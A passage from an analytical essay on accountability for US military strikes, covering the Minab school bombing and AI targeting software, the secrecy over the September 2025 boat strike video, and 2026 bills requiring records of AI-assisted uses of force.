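The last row matters because a "target" can be a whole compound. At Minab, Amnesty counted the school and 12 other structures, or 13 buildings in all. Keeping ten people working at a time for 24 hours would also require at least 20 people on 12-hour shifts.

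An average doesn't show how approvers divide their time. A single approver could spend 30 seconds on each of 900 isolated radar sites and missile launchers, which would take 450 minutes, and still have 9.9 minutes for each of the 100 targets closest to civilians. That would be a better use of the day than spending 86 seconds on every target.

A short review, like the 19-second approval in the invented drone strike, may be enough if careful work came before it. At Minab, the earlier work was the source of the error, so a quick approval would not have caught it. A longer review might not have helped either, because a commander could have studied the entry for half an hour and found only the old description, or left it open during a telephone call. But the commander might have caught the error in two minutes by looking at the picture from December 2025.

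Timing is more informative when it shows that a review was impossible. An officer who approved fifty targets within ten seconds could not plausibly have considered each one at that moment, but an interval of fourteen minutes proves much less about whether a review took place.

Rejections have a similar weakness. An approver who accepts all 1,000 targets may be careless, or may have staff who had already removed the bad ones. An armed force could test its approvers in exercises by planting files with known errors, such as a clinic labelled as a barracks, and counting how many they catch. Airport security services test X-ray screeners this way, with false images of weapons. The results would show the approvers' general performance, not their state of mind in a particular strike, but would give a reviewer some idea of how far to trust an approval.

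### Who decided to hit the school

US officials have mostly blamed people rather than AI. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the military inquiry examined whether AI was to blame, but that officials thought ordinary human error was more likely. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who built the target lists. They argued that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because even an internet search would have turned up the school. That is plausible if someone had asked for the search and the software could access the results. Later reports shifted some of the blame from analysts who overlooked the school to commanders who overrode warnings.

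Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. If Anthropic, which supplied the model, cannot tell, then finding out depends on logs that the military controls. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target. Hegseth's office referred reporters' questions about AI to CENTCOM, which declined to comment because of the investigation.

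At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-assisted decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Analysts cited by NDTV said the person in the loop may have neither the time nor the information to catch an error. Tech Brew reports that experts fear oversight is becoming a "rubber stamp".

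The officials have the better evidence about the origin of the error, because the false classification was years old. The US government said outdated databases also contributed to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, long before Maven. But the critics' argument can hold even if the AI did not choose the school. Maven speeds up planning but does not by itself update old intelligence. When leaders can strike ten times as many targets in a day, someone has to recheck ten times as many entries, and CNN's sources describe a staff that could not keep up. The software may have contributed in this way, though nobody has shown that commanders would have rechecked the Minab entry in a slower war.

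The approval was real if the approver had current information, could have refused or postponed the strike, and considered doing so. At Minab, the reported warnings suggest that commanders could have waited. If they knew the data were old and went ahead to save time, they exercised control but used it badly, which would make them more responsible. If the warnings reached only their staff, their approval was closer to a formality.

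### The inquiry and its missing report

US investigators have probably seen some of the data that would decide between these versions. Cohen reported for CNN in July 2026, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the first two stages of a standard damage assessment were complete within a week and indicated that the US was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered this stage by early July. Cohen's sources called that unprecedented for a strike of this importance.

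The Pentagon instead relied on a separate inquiry under a general from outside CENTCOM, an arrangement the military typically uses to make investigators more independent. The inquiry is administrative and can lead to disciplinary action, according to Reuters. The general submitted a first report in April. CENTCOM then held on to it and let only a handful of officers see what witnesses had said in interviews.

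Cohen's sources disagree about the reason. One said the Pentagon was in "damage control" after an earlier DIA assessment had contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and took longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the military. The official's account fits what is known about the target's history, but it does not explain why officers still planning strikes on Iran could not learn what had gone wrong.

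Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the government had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit. On 24 July, Kaine asked who still had to approve the report and by what criteria, and set a deadline of 14 August. A Senate committee voted to limit Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon releases the investigation, according to Amnesty International USA.

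CENTCOM has released similar files before, under the Freedom of Information Act. Researchers at the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School studied more than 200 of these investigations into civilian harm. Two people who have worked on this research write in Just Security that it revealed repeated shortcomings in the investigations, a pattern nobody could have found from a single file.

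If the target databases logged who opened each entry and who dismissed each warning, investigators can establish whether the person who approved the strike had seen that the information was out of date. In July, Trump said of the strike, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report," which may be true of what the commanders were thinking.

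## The boat strike of September 2025: secrecy and who may see the record

The Pentagon has withheld its report on Minab for months, and the full video of an earlier attack for longer. On 2 September 2025, US forces struck a small boat in the Caribbean that they said was carrying drugs. About 45 minutes later they struck again, killing two people who had survived the first strike. A camera filmed the attack, and the commander consulted a lawyer before the second strike. The attack probably left a much better record than most strikes do, but very few people are allowed to see it.

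### From the first strike to the second

The first strike killed nine people and left two survivors clinging to the wreckage, according to Democracy Now!'s *Went to Sea and Never Came Back* (2026). At the time, Admiral Frank Bradley headed Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which runs the military's most secretive units. He ordered the second strike about 45 minutes later, according to The Intercept's *Boat Strike Survivors Clung to Wreckage for Some 45 Minutes* (2025).

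Good Morning America reported that President Trump announced the attack on social media, said it had killed 11 "narcoterrorists", and posted a video that showed only one hit. The White House confirmed on 1 December that there had been more than one strike. The posted clip may be genuine, but viewers could not have learned from it that anyone had survived the first hit.

### Who ordered what

On 28 November 2025 The Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given a spoken order, before the first strike, to kill everyone on board. The Post's *Video shows second strike hit before survivors could flip naro-boat, lawmakers say* reports that Bradley ordered the second strike to comply with Hegseth's order.

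Hegseth gave a different account. He said he watched the first strike live, left for another meeting and learned a couple of hours later that Bradley had decided to sink the boat. In remarks quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), he said Bradley had "complete authority" to do so. A defence official said Hegseth gave no further orders between the two strikes, according to PBS News' *Trump and Hegseth distance themselves from follow-on strike on suspected drug boat*.

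Bradley briefed lawmakers behind closed doors on 4 December. Afterwards, members of both parties said he had testified that Hegseth gave no "kill them all" order, the BBC reported (Pigliucci, FitzGerald and Drenon, 2025). But according to a news report archived by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, Bradley was acting on an order from Hegseth to sink the boat, destroy the drugs and kill the people transporting them.

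These accounts may conflict less than they seem. Hegseth could have approved an attack meant to kill the crew, said nothing about survivors and left the room. Bradley could then truthfully deny that anyone had told him to kill survivors. The exact words matter because the law of war forbids an order that there be no survivors, even if nobody carries it out. The written execute order, which sets out what a commander may attack and for what purpose, should show whether it covered survivors. A spoken instruction would be in the record only if someone recorded it or wrote it down.

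It also matters whether the second strike had its own approval. If Bradley's staff treated it as the end of the first, the log might contain a single approval from before anyone was in the water. A rule that every engagement needs a separate approval would have required a new entry, with reasons that accounted for the survivors.

### Shipwreck and surrender

The Second Geneva Convention, which the United States has ratified, protects members of armed forces who are shipwrecked. Additional Protocol I extends the term to anyone in peril at sea, including civilians, who refrains from hostile acts. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the Pentagon's law of war manual uses an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. Legal experts said in PBS News' *What the law says about killing survivors of a boat strike* (2025) that a second strike on the survivors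 would have been a crime.

*U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025) reports that Bradley asked Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, JSOC's top lawyer, for advice before ordering the strike that killed the survivors. The title points to a possible confusion between two grounds for protection. A person can become hors de combat by surrendering, but a shipwrecked person is protected without surrendering and loses that protection by committing a hostile act.

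The legal argument depends heavily on what the two survivors did in those 45 minutes. Two sources in CBS News' *Survivors of Sept. 2 boat strike were waving before second attack* said the survivors were waving overhead, and one of the sources said they might have been calling for help or trying to wave off another strike. A source in WDEF's *Survivors in boat strike were trying to climb back onto vessel* said they tried to climb back on board and salvage some of the drugs. They also appeared to be in communication with others, and boats nearby could have picked them up.

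The video should show whether the survivors waved and whether they climbed onto the wreck. It would be less useful for working out why, since a person in danger of drowning would also climb onto it. If they did contact another boat, only the content of the message would show whether they were asking for rescue.

Hegseth defended the second strike as a decision to "sink the boat and eliminate the threat". On that account, the target was the wreck, perhaps with its cargo, and not the people. Lawyers would then have to ask whether a disabled boat was still a lawful target and whether destroying it could justify killing two shipwrecked people. This defence would fail if Bradley was aiming at the survivors. The aim point, the order and the staff's messages would help to show whether sinking the boat was his reason at the time or a later explanation.

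Bradley had about 45 minutes, whereas the operator in the invented strike at the treeline had eight seconds to notice a surrender. That is enough time to watch the survivors closely, consult a lawyer and ask whether any ship could pick them up. A delay that long should also have left more evidence, including Bradley's question to Hamaguchi, her answer and any discussion of a rescue.

All of this assumes that the law of armed conflict applies. The government reportedly claims to be in an armed conflict with drug cartels. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) rejects that claim and argues that the people on the boats are civilians, whom the government must try to arrest. If the ACLU is right, the first strike was unlawful too, and the video would matter mainly as evidence of intent. *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) reports that a Pentagon report of August 2026 counted no civilian deaths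 in any of the boat strikes. If officials treat everyone on board as a fighter, a procedure triggered by a report of civilian deaths will never begin.

### Who has seen the video

| Date | Event | Who got access |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2025 | Trump posts an edited clip of one hit | Everyone |
| Mid-November 2025 | The administration shows its legal memo on the strikes | Members of Congress and their staffs |
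| 4 December 2025 | Bradley shows a fuller video | Senior lawmakers |
| 16 December 2025 | Hegseth refuses to publish the unedited video | The armed services committees, he says |
| June 2026 | The Pentagon defends its refusal in court | Nobody new |
| 30 September 2026 | A judge orders the government to hand over the legal memo | The judge alone |

The video Bradley showed was much clearer and more zoomed-in than the public clip, according to the report archived by Airwars. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said he was "deeply disturbed" and asked the Pentagon to publish the video. Trump had seemed willing the day before, telling reporters, "Whatever they have we'd certainly release, no problem," Good Morning America reported.

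Hegseth refused on 16 December, calling the recording "top secret" and citing department policy, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Pentagon later turned down a formal request from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. POGO's *Pentagon Refuses Legal Demand to Release Video That Reportedly Shows U.S. Military* counts at least 46 clips of boat strikes that the military did release, including one of the first hit on 2 September.

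Members of Congress are entitled to see classified material by virtue of their office, so they had trouble getting the video because the Pentagon could choose whether to show it to them, not because it was secret, as Lisa Desjardins explained in PBS News' *What's in the massive spending bill giving the military more funding*. Federal law already required the Pentagon to send execute orders to the armed services committees within 15 days, but the Pentagon reportedly had not done so for the boat strikes.

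Congress responded through the defense authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. The act withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until he gave the two committees the unedited video of strikes on "designated terrorist organizations" in the region, according to Army Times' *House passes defense policy bill that pushes boat strike video release* (2025). Congress also pressed to see the orders to use lethal force. The act required Hegseth to brief lawmakers as well, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Bill Mandates Hegseth Briefings on Drug-Boat Strikes* (2025). The House passed it by 312 votes to 112 on 10 December, and Trump signed it eight days later.

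Losing travel money is a mild penalty for a department with a budget of about $900 billion, though it is embarrassing for the secretary. Hegseth could also comply fully without the public seeing the video, because the act only requires him to give it to the committees.

The campaign continued through 2026. By 10 November it had killed at least 240 people, according to *Hegseth calls boat strikes ‘lawful’ and 'successful' after calls for impeachment* (Roza, 2026). On 9 November, the Republican congressman Thomas Massie had filed articles of impeachment against Hegseth, one of them over the boat strikes. Hegseth answered that every operation was lawful and that Congress had been notified. A strike on 30 November killed six more people, according to *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026).

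Democrats won the House in the November midterms. Adam Smith, who is due to chair its armed services committee, promised to call in the officials who made decisions about the strikes, according to Raw Story's *‘Ugly fight’ looms as Dems vow to rip open Hegseth’s deadly secret* (2026). A chair with a majority can issue subpoenas, which Reed could not do on his own from the minority. Smith also wants to cut off funding for the strikes, but expects Trump to veto that. *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (Bert, 2026), by a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, argues that a united Congress could end the killings through the defense act.

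### The lawsuits

Anyone may request government records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and sue if an agency refuses. The New York Times and its reporter Charlie Savage asked for the full surveillance videos of the first boat strike and of two others that officials had said left survivors. *New FOIA Lawsuit* (Savage, 2025) explains why they chose these three. In June 2026 the Pentagon told a federal judge in New York that it was withholding the footage to protect national security (Lotshaw, 2026, *Feds Say NYT Boat Strike Video Request Risks Security Harm*). POGO is also suing for the video of the 2 September strike, and the watchdog American Oversight is suing for other records of that strike and of one on 15 September.

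The ACLU and two other groups have had more success seeking a different document, the Justice Department memo that argues the strikes are legal. The memo also reportedly says that people who took part are immune from prosecution. On 30 September 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected two of the government's grounds for withholding it, the privileges for internal deliberations and for lawyers' advice. Those privileges do not cover an agency's working law, and he found that the Pentagon had treated the memo as its "effective law and policy" for the strikes, according to ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026).

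Engelmayer left open whether the memo was protected as advice to the president. To decide that, he ordered the government to give him the memo and say who had seen it. The government had said that only four paper copies existed, one at the Pentagon. According to ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026), the judge observed that a commander could follow the memo without having read it if someone had passed on its conclusions. This is another reason for a strike record to state what legal guidance the approver had received and in what form, since a summary could omit a limit in the memo.

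The government asked the judge to reconsider, and he ruled on that request on 27 October. On 18 November, the government was still answering his questions about a new sworn statement, according to the list of filings in the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*.

The families of two Trinidadian men killed in another boat strike sued in January 2026. Their lawsuit could in principle force the government to disclose more, but it may be dismissed before then. The government asked the court to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction, without addressing whether the strike was lawful, according to The Center Square's *U.S. seeks dismissal of lawsuit over deadly boat strikes*.

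### What a strike record can give away

The military has good reasons to protect much of a strike record:

| Part of the record | What an enemy could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Full-quality video | How small an object the camera can make out, and from how far away |
| On-screen readings | The aircraft's height, distance and route |
| Reasons for suspecting the target | Which phone was tapped or which associate was an informer |
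| Times of messages and shots | How long a target has between discovery and attack |
| Rules of engagement | How to behave so that a crew may not fire |
| Names and voices | Whom to threaten, bribe or kill |

A published video frame can reveal how much detail the camera captures. If a boat of a known model, 12 metres long, spans 600 pixels, each pixel covers 2 centimetres. If the on-screen readings put the aircraft 6 kilometres away, an analyst can work out that each pixel would cover 4 centimetres at 12 kilometres. Smugglers, and any state they sold the information to, would then have a good idea of how close the aircraft must be for its images to show whether an object is a rifle or a fishing rod. The military may be using the same cameras to watch far more dangerous enemies elsewhere.

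Intelligence sources need even stronger protection. If US officials knew from an intercepted radio call that the survivors were communicating with others, releasing that part of the record would warn smugglers to stop using that kind of radio. If the first tip came from an informer, a detail such as the boat's departure time might be enough to identify that person. Individually harmless releases can also reveal sensitive information when combined. Democracy Now! counted nearly 70 strikes in the first year, and a full set of videos with times and positions might reveal where the aircraft patrol and where they do not.

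A military lawyer who expects her advice to be published may give it by telephone instead of in writing. Officers may stop writing down their doubts, which were the most valuable part of the record at Uruzgan. A commander may also hesitate to approve a lawful attack if a short clip of it would look terrible to people who have not seen the intelligence. If a court orders the release of a record and the military was right about the damage, the court cannot make the information secret again.

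These arguments justify withholding some parts of the record much more clearly than others. The law protecting shipwrecked people is public, so disclosing an instruction to spare them would tell smugglers nothing new. Bradley's and Hamaguchi's names are also public. The Pentagon has released 46 clips, so it does not consider all footage of boat strikes too dangerous to publish, though it can reasonably answer that those clips are blurry and the withheld video is sharp. Disclosing when Bradley gave his order and the reason he gave for it would be less likely to expose a camera or informer.

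### The rule against classifying a crime

President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 sets the main rules for classifying information in the United States. Section 1.7 bars officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, to "conceal violations of law" or prevent embarrassment. POGO cited this rule against the Pentagon's refusal in 2026, which indicates that the order still applied, although a president can amend or revoke it.

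The rule is weaker than it sounds because it depends on the official's purpose. If a video shows a crime but also reveals how good the camera is, an official can cite the camera as the reason for withholding it, and a critic would have to prove that this was not the real reason. US appeals courts have accepted that records of illegal conduct can be properly classified. The order also leaves the first decision with the department that carried out the strike and creates no right enforceable in court.

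FOIA gives requesters a better route because it lets a judge review whether information is properly classified. Judges usually accept the government's explanation if it is logical and plausible. But the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York held in *American Civil Liberties Union et al v. Department of Defense et al* (2020) that the Pentagon's secrecy claim had become "illogical and implausible" after the Pentagon released a report on an ambush in Niger. The boat strike clips could support a similar argument. It would be strongest for facts the government has already confirmed, such as the second strike, and weaker for the sharper picture.

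A president can also declassify a record without waiting for a court. Trump could have ordered the release of the video on the day he said it would be "no problem".

### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine members of his extended family, including seven children (ACLU, 2022). The Pentagon first defended the strike and later called it a tragic mistake. The New York Times sued US Central Command under FOIA. Central Command declassified the footage and posted it on its website on 19 January 2022, 143 days after the strike (Associated Press, *Pentagon releases first video of botched Kabul airstrike*, 2022).

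The release included about 25 minutes of video, reportedly from two Reaper drones, showing the courtyard before, during and after the missile hit. The images were indistinct, according to Gulf Today's *Pentagon releases first video of botched Kabul airstrike* (2022). A year later, The New York Times obtained 66 redacted pages of a military investigation through another FOIA release, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023).

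So the US military can publish video of a disastrous strike within five months, even when it comes from armed drones and shows the minutes before the missile hit. But the Pentagon had less to lose by releasing the Kabul video, because it had already admitted the mistake, US troops had left the country, and an earlier inquiry had found errors but no criminal negligence. The boat strikes were continuing while officials fought the release of the September video, and that video could be evidence against a named admiral. More caution is legitimate because the tactics are still in use, but under section 1.7 officials cannot justify it by the video's possible use as evidence against the admiral.

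### Showing the record to some people

A cleared reviewer can see the whole file without publishing any of it. Congress tried a version of this on 4 December 2025, but lawmakers gave conflicting descriptions of what the survivors were doing, and the public could not tell which was accurate. Reviewers without a party interest, such as retired military judges, might produce a more credible account, particularly if they had to publish a list of events with times. They would need the chat, the orders and the lawyer's advice as well as the video. With the video alone, they would be like someone who watched the Uruzgan footage without hearing the crew.

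The Pentagon's inspector general has staff with security clearances and the power to demand documents. In December 2025 it published a report criticising Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to share details of strikes in Yemen. But the law lets the secretary stop an inspector general's inquiry into sensitive operational plans or intelligence, as long as Congress is told. The president can also dismiss the inspector general.

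Courts can examine secrets in private, as Engelmayer decided to do with the legal memo. But in a FOIA case, the judge decides only whether the public may see a document and does not rule on the killing. A criminal court could examine the order and the video in closed session and give the public a summary. Someone would first have to bring charges, though, and the Justice Department, which handles federal prosecutions, wrote the memo that reportedly promises immunity.

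Redaction works well for text and on-screen readings but is harder for the picture itself. At 2 centimetres per pixel, a raised arm 10 centimetres thick is five pixels wide. If the Pentagon blurred the video to 10 centimetres per pixel to hide the camera's quality, the arm would be one pixel wide, and a viewer might not see the survivors wave. The Pentagon could instead blur the boat and sea, publish a few sharper frames of the survivors, and let a reviewer with security clearance confirm that the selection was fair. Hashes could show that the frames came from the original file.

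Delaying release of the record can protect crews, as in Ukraine, but it protects informers less, because they may still be in danger decades later. Executive Order 13526 normally requires declassification within ten years, and allows up to 25 for more sensitive information. Even ten years would be too long for the survivors' families or for a Congress that must decide whether to fund the next strike. Releasing the times, the orders on survivors and a redacted video after a fixed period of one or two years would be more useful, with an extension only if a reviewer outside the chain of command agreed.

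None of these arrangements helps if the files no longer exist. After another strike in October 2025, the US Navy took two survivors aboard the USS Iwo Jima, where personnel were reportedly ordered to delete photographs and video of them. American Oversight (2025) asked the National Archives, which oversees the preservation of federal records, to have the material recovered. American Oversight says that in March 2026 the Archives declined to open a case and the Navy referred to an "ongoing investigation". A classified file can still be opened later if it is preserved, so a duty to preserve strike records has to apply from the moment of the attack, before anyone decides who may see them.

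## The US bills of 2026: a legal duty to keep records

Congress had to withhold part of Hegseth's travel budget to press for the boat strike video. In June 2026, a little over three months after the Minab strike, senators introduced bills that would make the Pentagon keep records whenever its weapons use AI. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682) on 4 June, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697, the HALO Act) on 8 June. The armed services committees of both chambers also wrote rules on AI and the use of force into their drafts of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. None of these texts had become law by early December.

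### What the Pentagon already requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote an analyst at the Congressional Research Service as saying that this does not mean manual control. A person may assess the area and deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. Such a weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before it enters operations. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for an urgent military need.

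The 2023 version of the directive also calls for technology that relevant staff can audit, but does not require a record of each approval. The Pentagon's "traceable" principle, one of five it adopted for AI in February 2020, covers understanding and documenting how engineers built a system. In the invented strike at the treeline, the principle could help a reviewer find out why the software labelled the man "armed person", but not what the commander saw before giving permission.

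Civilian-harm policy applies later, once someone suspects that an operation has hurt civilians. An instruction of December 2023 sets out how commands should assess and respond to reports of such harm. In 2025 the Pentagon reportedly moved to close the office that oversaw this work. The instruction seems to still be in force, since the Senate committee's draft, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), calls for a progress report on its implementation. Kelly's bill would re-establish a civilian-harm office by law.

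All of this is policy, which an administration can rewrite without a vote in Congress. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. Earlier defense acts entitle the armed services committees to a briefing on any change to the directive, and last year's act also entitles them to an unclassified notice within 30 days of each waiver that lets a weapon skip its review. Lawmakers have no comparable right to learn who approved a strike with such a weapon.

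### What each text would put on record

The Senate committee's draft largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and takes substantial parts from Kelly's bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Republican majority accepted the draft. The draft would prohibit lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

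The House committee chose to have the Pentagon revise its own policies. One provision gives the Pentagon a year to update its rules on autonomous weapons. Another requires guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

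| Text | Records it calls for | People it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Auditable technology, but no record of each approval | None for individual strikes |
| "Traceable" principle | Documentation of methods, data sources and design | None |
| Civilian-harm instruction | Assessments of reported harm | None as approver |
| S. 4682 (Kelly) | Target selection data, decision logic and operator actions | None by name |
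| HALO Act (Schiff) | The same three kinds of data | A "designated commander" |
| Senate committee draft | Target selection data and logic | None in the Arms Control Association's summary |
| House committee draft | Whatever the revised policy requires | Those who authorise, supervise and terminate the use of force |

The Arms Control Association's summary of the Senate draft does not mention operator actions. If the final law also omitted them, a log could comply by recording why the software chose a target, even if it did not show that anyone approved the attack.

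The House passed its NDAA on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version for the same reason a week earlier (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. Lawmakers were still considering additions to the bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president. If they do not do so before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, all these bills lapse.

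### Which strikes would be covered

The duty to keep records under Kelly's and Schiff's bills depends on whether a system is autonomous or uses AI, not on whether it kills someone. If the helicopters at Uruzgan attacked today with the same equipment, neither bill would require a record. Neither would require one for the 2025 boat strike, unless AI helped to find or attack the boat.

Kelly's bill applies to any "artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops, buys or operates. The bill does not define the term, but it seems broad enough to include Maven. The records clause in Schiff's HALO Act covers only weapon systems, including weapons whose software only recommends or ranks targets. Section 10 of the act exempts systems that are not weapons and systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets. The Pentagon could argue that Maven is planning software and therefore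 exempt. If that argument succeeded, the clause would not cover the software at the centre of the dispute over Minab.

The HALO Act would still require reports to Congress on significant operational uses of AI, whether or not they involve a weapon, including a detailed account of any incident that killed or injured civilians. But the Pentagon would write those reports afterwards, perhaps from logs the act did not require it to keep. The House guidelines fit Maven better because they expressly cover operational planning and target development.

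Section 10 also exempts munitions "manually guided by the human operator, such as laser- or wire-guided munitions". This might cover an explosive drone that an operator steers through an optical fibre, as crews do in Ukraine. The exemption makes sense for a law about AI, since a person steers the drone to its target, but less sense for a law about accountability for killing, because the operator can still attack someone who is surrendering.

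### How much the three kinds of data would show

"Target selection data" would presumably include the box round the man at the treeline, the label and the score of 0.87. "Human operator actions" should cover the request, the commander's permission and the release. Neither bill lists the picture as it appeared on screen, the clock times, the impact or any warnings that reached the approver.

Both bills require records detailed enough for someone to review compliance after an engagement. A lawyer could reasonably argue that such a review is impossible unless the records include times and what the screen displayed. But under Kelly's bill, the review covers only whether the system met the bill's general requirements, chiefly that it enables people to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". The bill defines this as the ability to understand the weapon's context, to supervise or stop its use,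 and to ensure compliance with the law. A log could therefore satisfy the clause by showing that the commander had a working stop button and adequate information, even if the commander never looked at the screen.

The HALO Act is stricter here because the designated commander "shall exercise ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". A reviewer would have to check what the commander did, not only what the equipment allowed. But the records clause doesn't require the commander's reasons or the time spent on the decision, so the log might not show what the commander did.

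Neither bill defines "decision logic", which is hard to apply to image recognition. A neural network computes its score from millions of numerical settings and has no list of reasons to record. The most useful interpretation would require storing the software version, its settings and the exact picture it received. An engineer could then run the picture again, check that the score was 0.87, and test whether the score fell when the rifle was edited out.

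### One commander for a class of engagements

The HALO Act requires the Pentagon to identify an accountable commander for "each engagement or class of engagements". Suppose a commander authorises a drone to attack armed men within a two-kilometre square between 14:00 and 16:00, and it carries out five attacks. The log could contain one human authorisation and five choices by the machine, and nobody would have approved any of the five strikes individually.

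Other parts of the act suggest that this would be legal. The act regulates weapons that select and engage targets without further human input but does not ban them. These weapons must stay within a set time, area and "designated set of potential targets", as the drone in the example does. A weapon that loses contact must not attack targets, or general classes of targets, that an operator has not selected beforehand, which implies that an operator can select a general class beforehand.

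There are two arguments for a stricter reading. The commander must exercise judgment and control, which is hard to do over a person nobody has seen. The act also exempts defensive systems when there is too little time for "individual human authorization of each engagement", an exemption that would be unnecessary if individual authorisation were never expected. Both arguments have merit, but the plain words "class of engagements" would support a looser reading by the Pentagon. Those words are harder to justify given the exemption, which already covers missile defence, the clearest example of a weapon that cannot wait for a person. If Congress wants a decision on each strike, it should delete "or class of engagements" and require a person to select each target or specific group.

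Another difficulty is that the act defines the designated commander as the most senior commissioned officer with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. Read literally, that could be a general in charge of a whole region. Holding generals accountable has some merit, because they can set a pace that leaves nobody time to check targets. But the same name could appear on thousands of records, and the act does not expressly require the name of whoever approved the particular strike. The House draft is better on this point, because it calls for procedures to identify the "commanders or operators responsible for authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force.

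### Who decides what is practicable

Kelly's bill requires records only "to the maximum extent practicable". The duty falls on the secretary of defense, who would in practice decide what that means. The bill sets no test for what is practicable and does not require a written reason for leaving a recorder out. The secretary would have to report to Congress on steps taken to comply, first within a year and then every six months, but the reports would not have to list the weapons that keep no records.

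The bill provides one partial check. Before the Pentagon fields a weapon that can select and attack targets without human supervision, its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to certify that the weapon complies. That review could cover the recorder, but weapons that a human supervises would not need the certificate. The director also works in the secretary's office and reports to the secretary, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut the director's office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

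It is sensible to make some allowance for what is practicable, since a cheap drone may explode or lose its link before it can send the last seconds of video. Limited storage is a poor reason for incomplete records, because a 90-second record takes up only about 56 megabytes. Congress could require the secretary to name each weapon that cannot keep full records, explain why and notify the committees, as the law already requires for waivers of Directive 3000.09.

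The HALO Act's records clause has no such qualification. About a year after enactment, the secretary would have to attest which existing systems comply and "immediately cease all use" of the rest, the strongest sanction in either bill. However, the same paragraph calls for a justification, "if any", for continuing to use a non-compliant system while the Pentagon fixes it. An official could cite that as permission to keep using the system, so the final text would need to state which instruction prevails.

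### Retention, tampering and access

For comparison, Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, a law for civilian uses, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the records must show at least when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can lift that rule for police and border authorities.

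| Question | S. 4682 | HALO Act | EU AI Act, remote biometric identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long must the logs survive? | No period given | No period given | At least six months |
| What protects them from alteration? | Nothing specific | "Secure logging" and anti-tamper mechanisms | No tamper-evident log required |
| Who outside the user gets information? | Congress, in classified briefings on trends | Congress, in reports on systems and incidents | Authorities, which can request logs |
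| What happens after a violation? | Unsupervised weapons without a certificate stay out of service | Use of the system must stop | Companies risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

Article 2 exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. The law would therefore require a log to name the people who verified a face match made by police software, but not one made by a targeting system for a missile strike. In late 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, originally due to apply from August 2026. Article 12 still shows that legislators can list the fields a log must contain instead of leaving the user to decide what is "sufficient".

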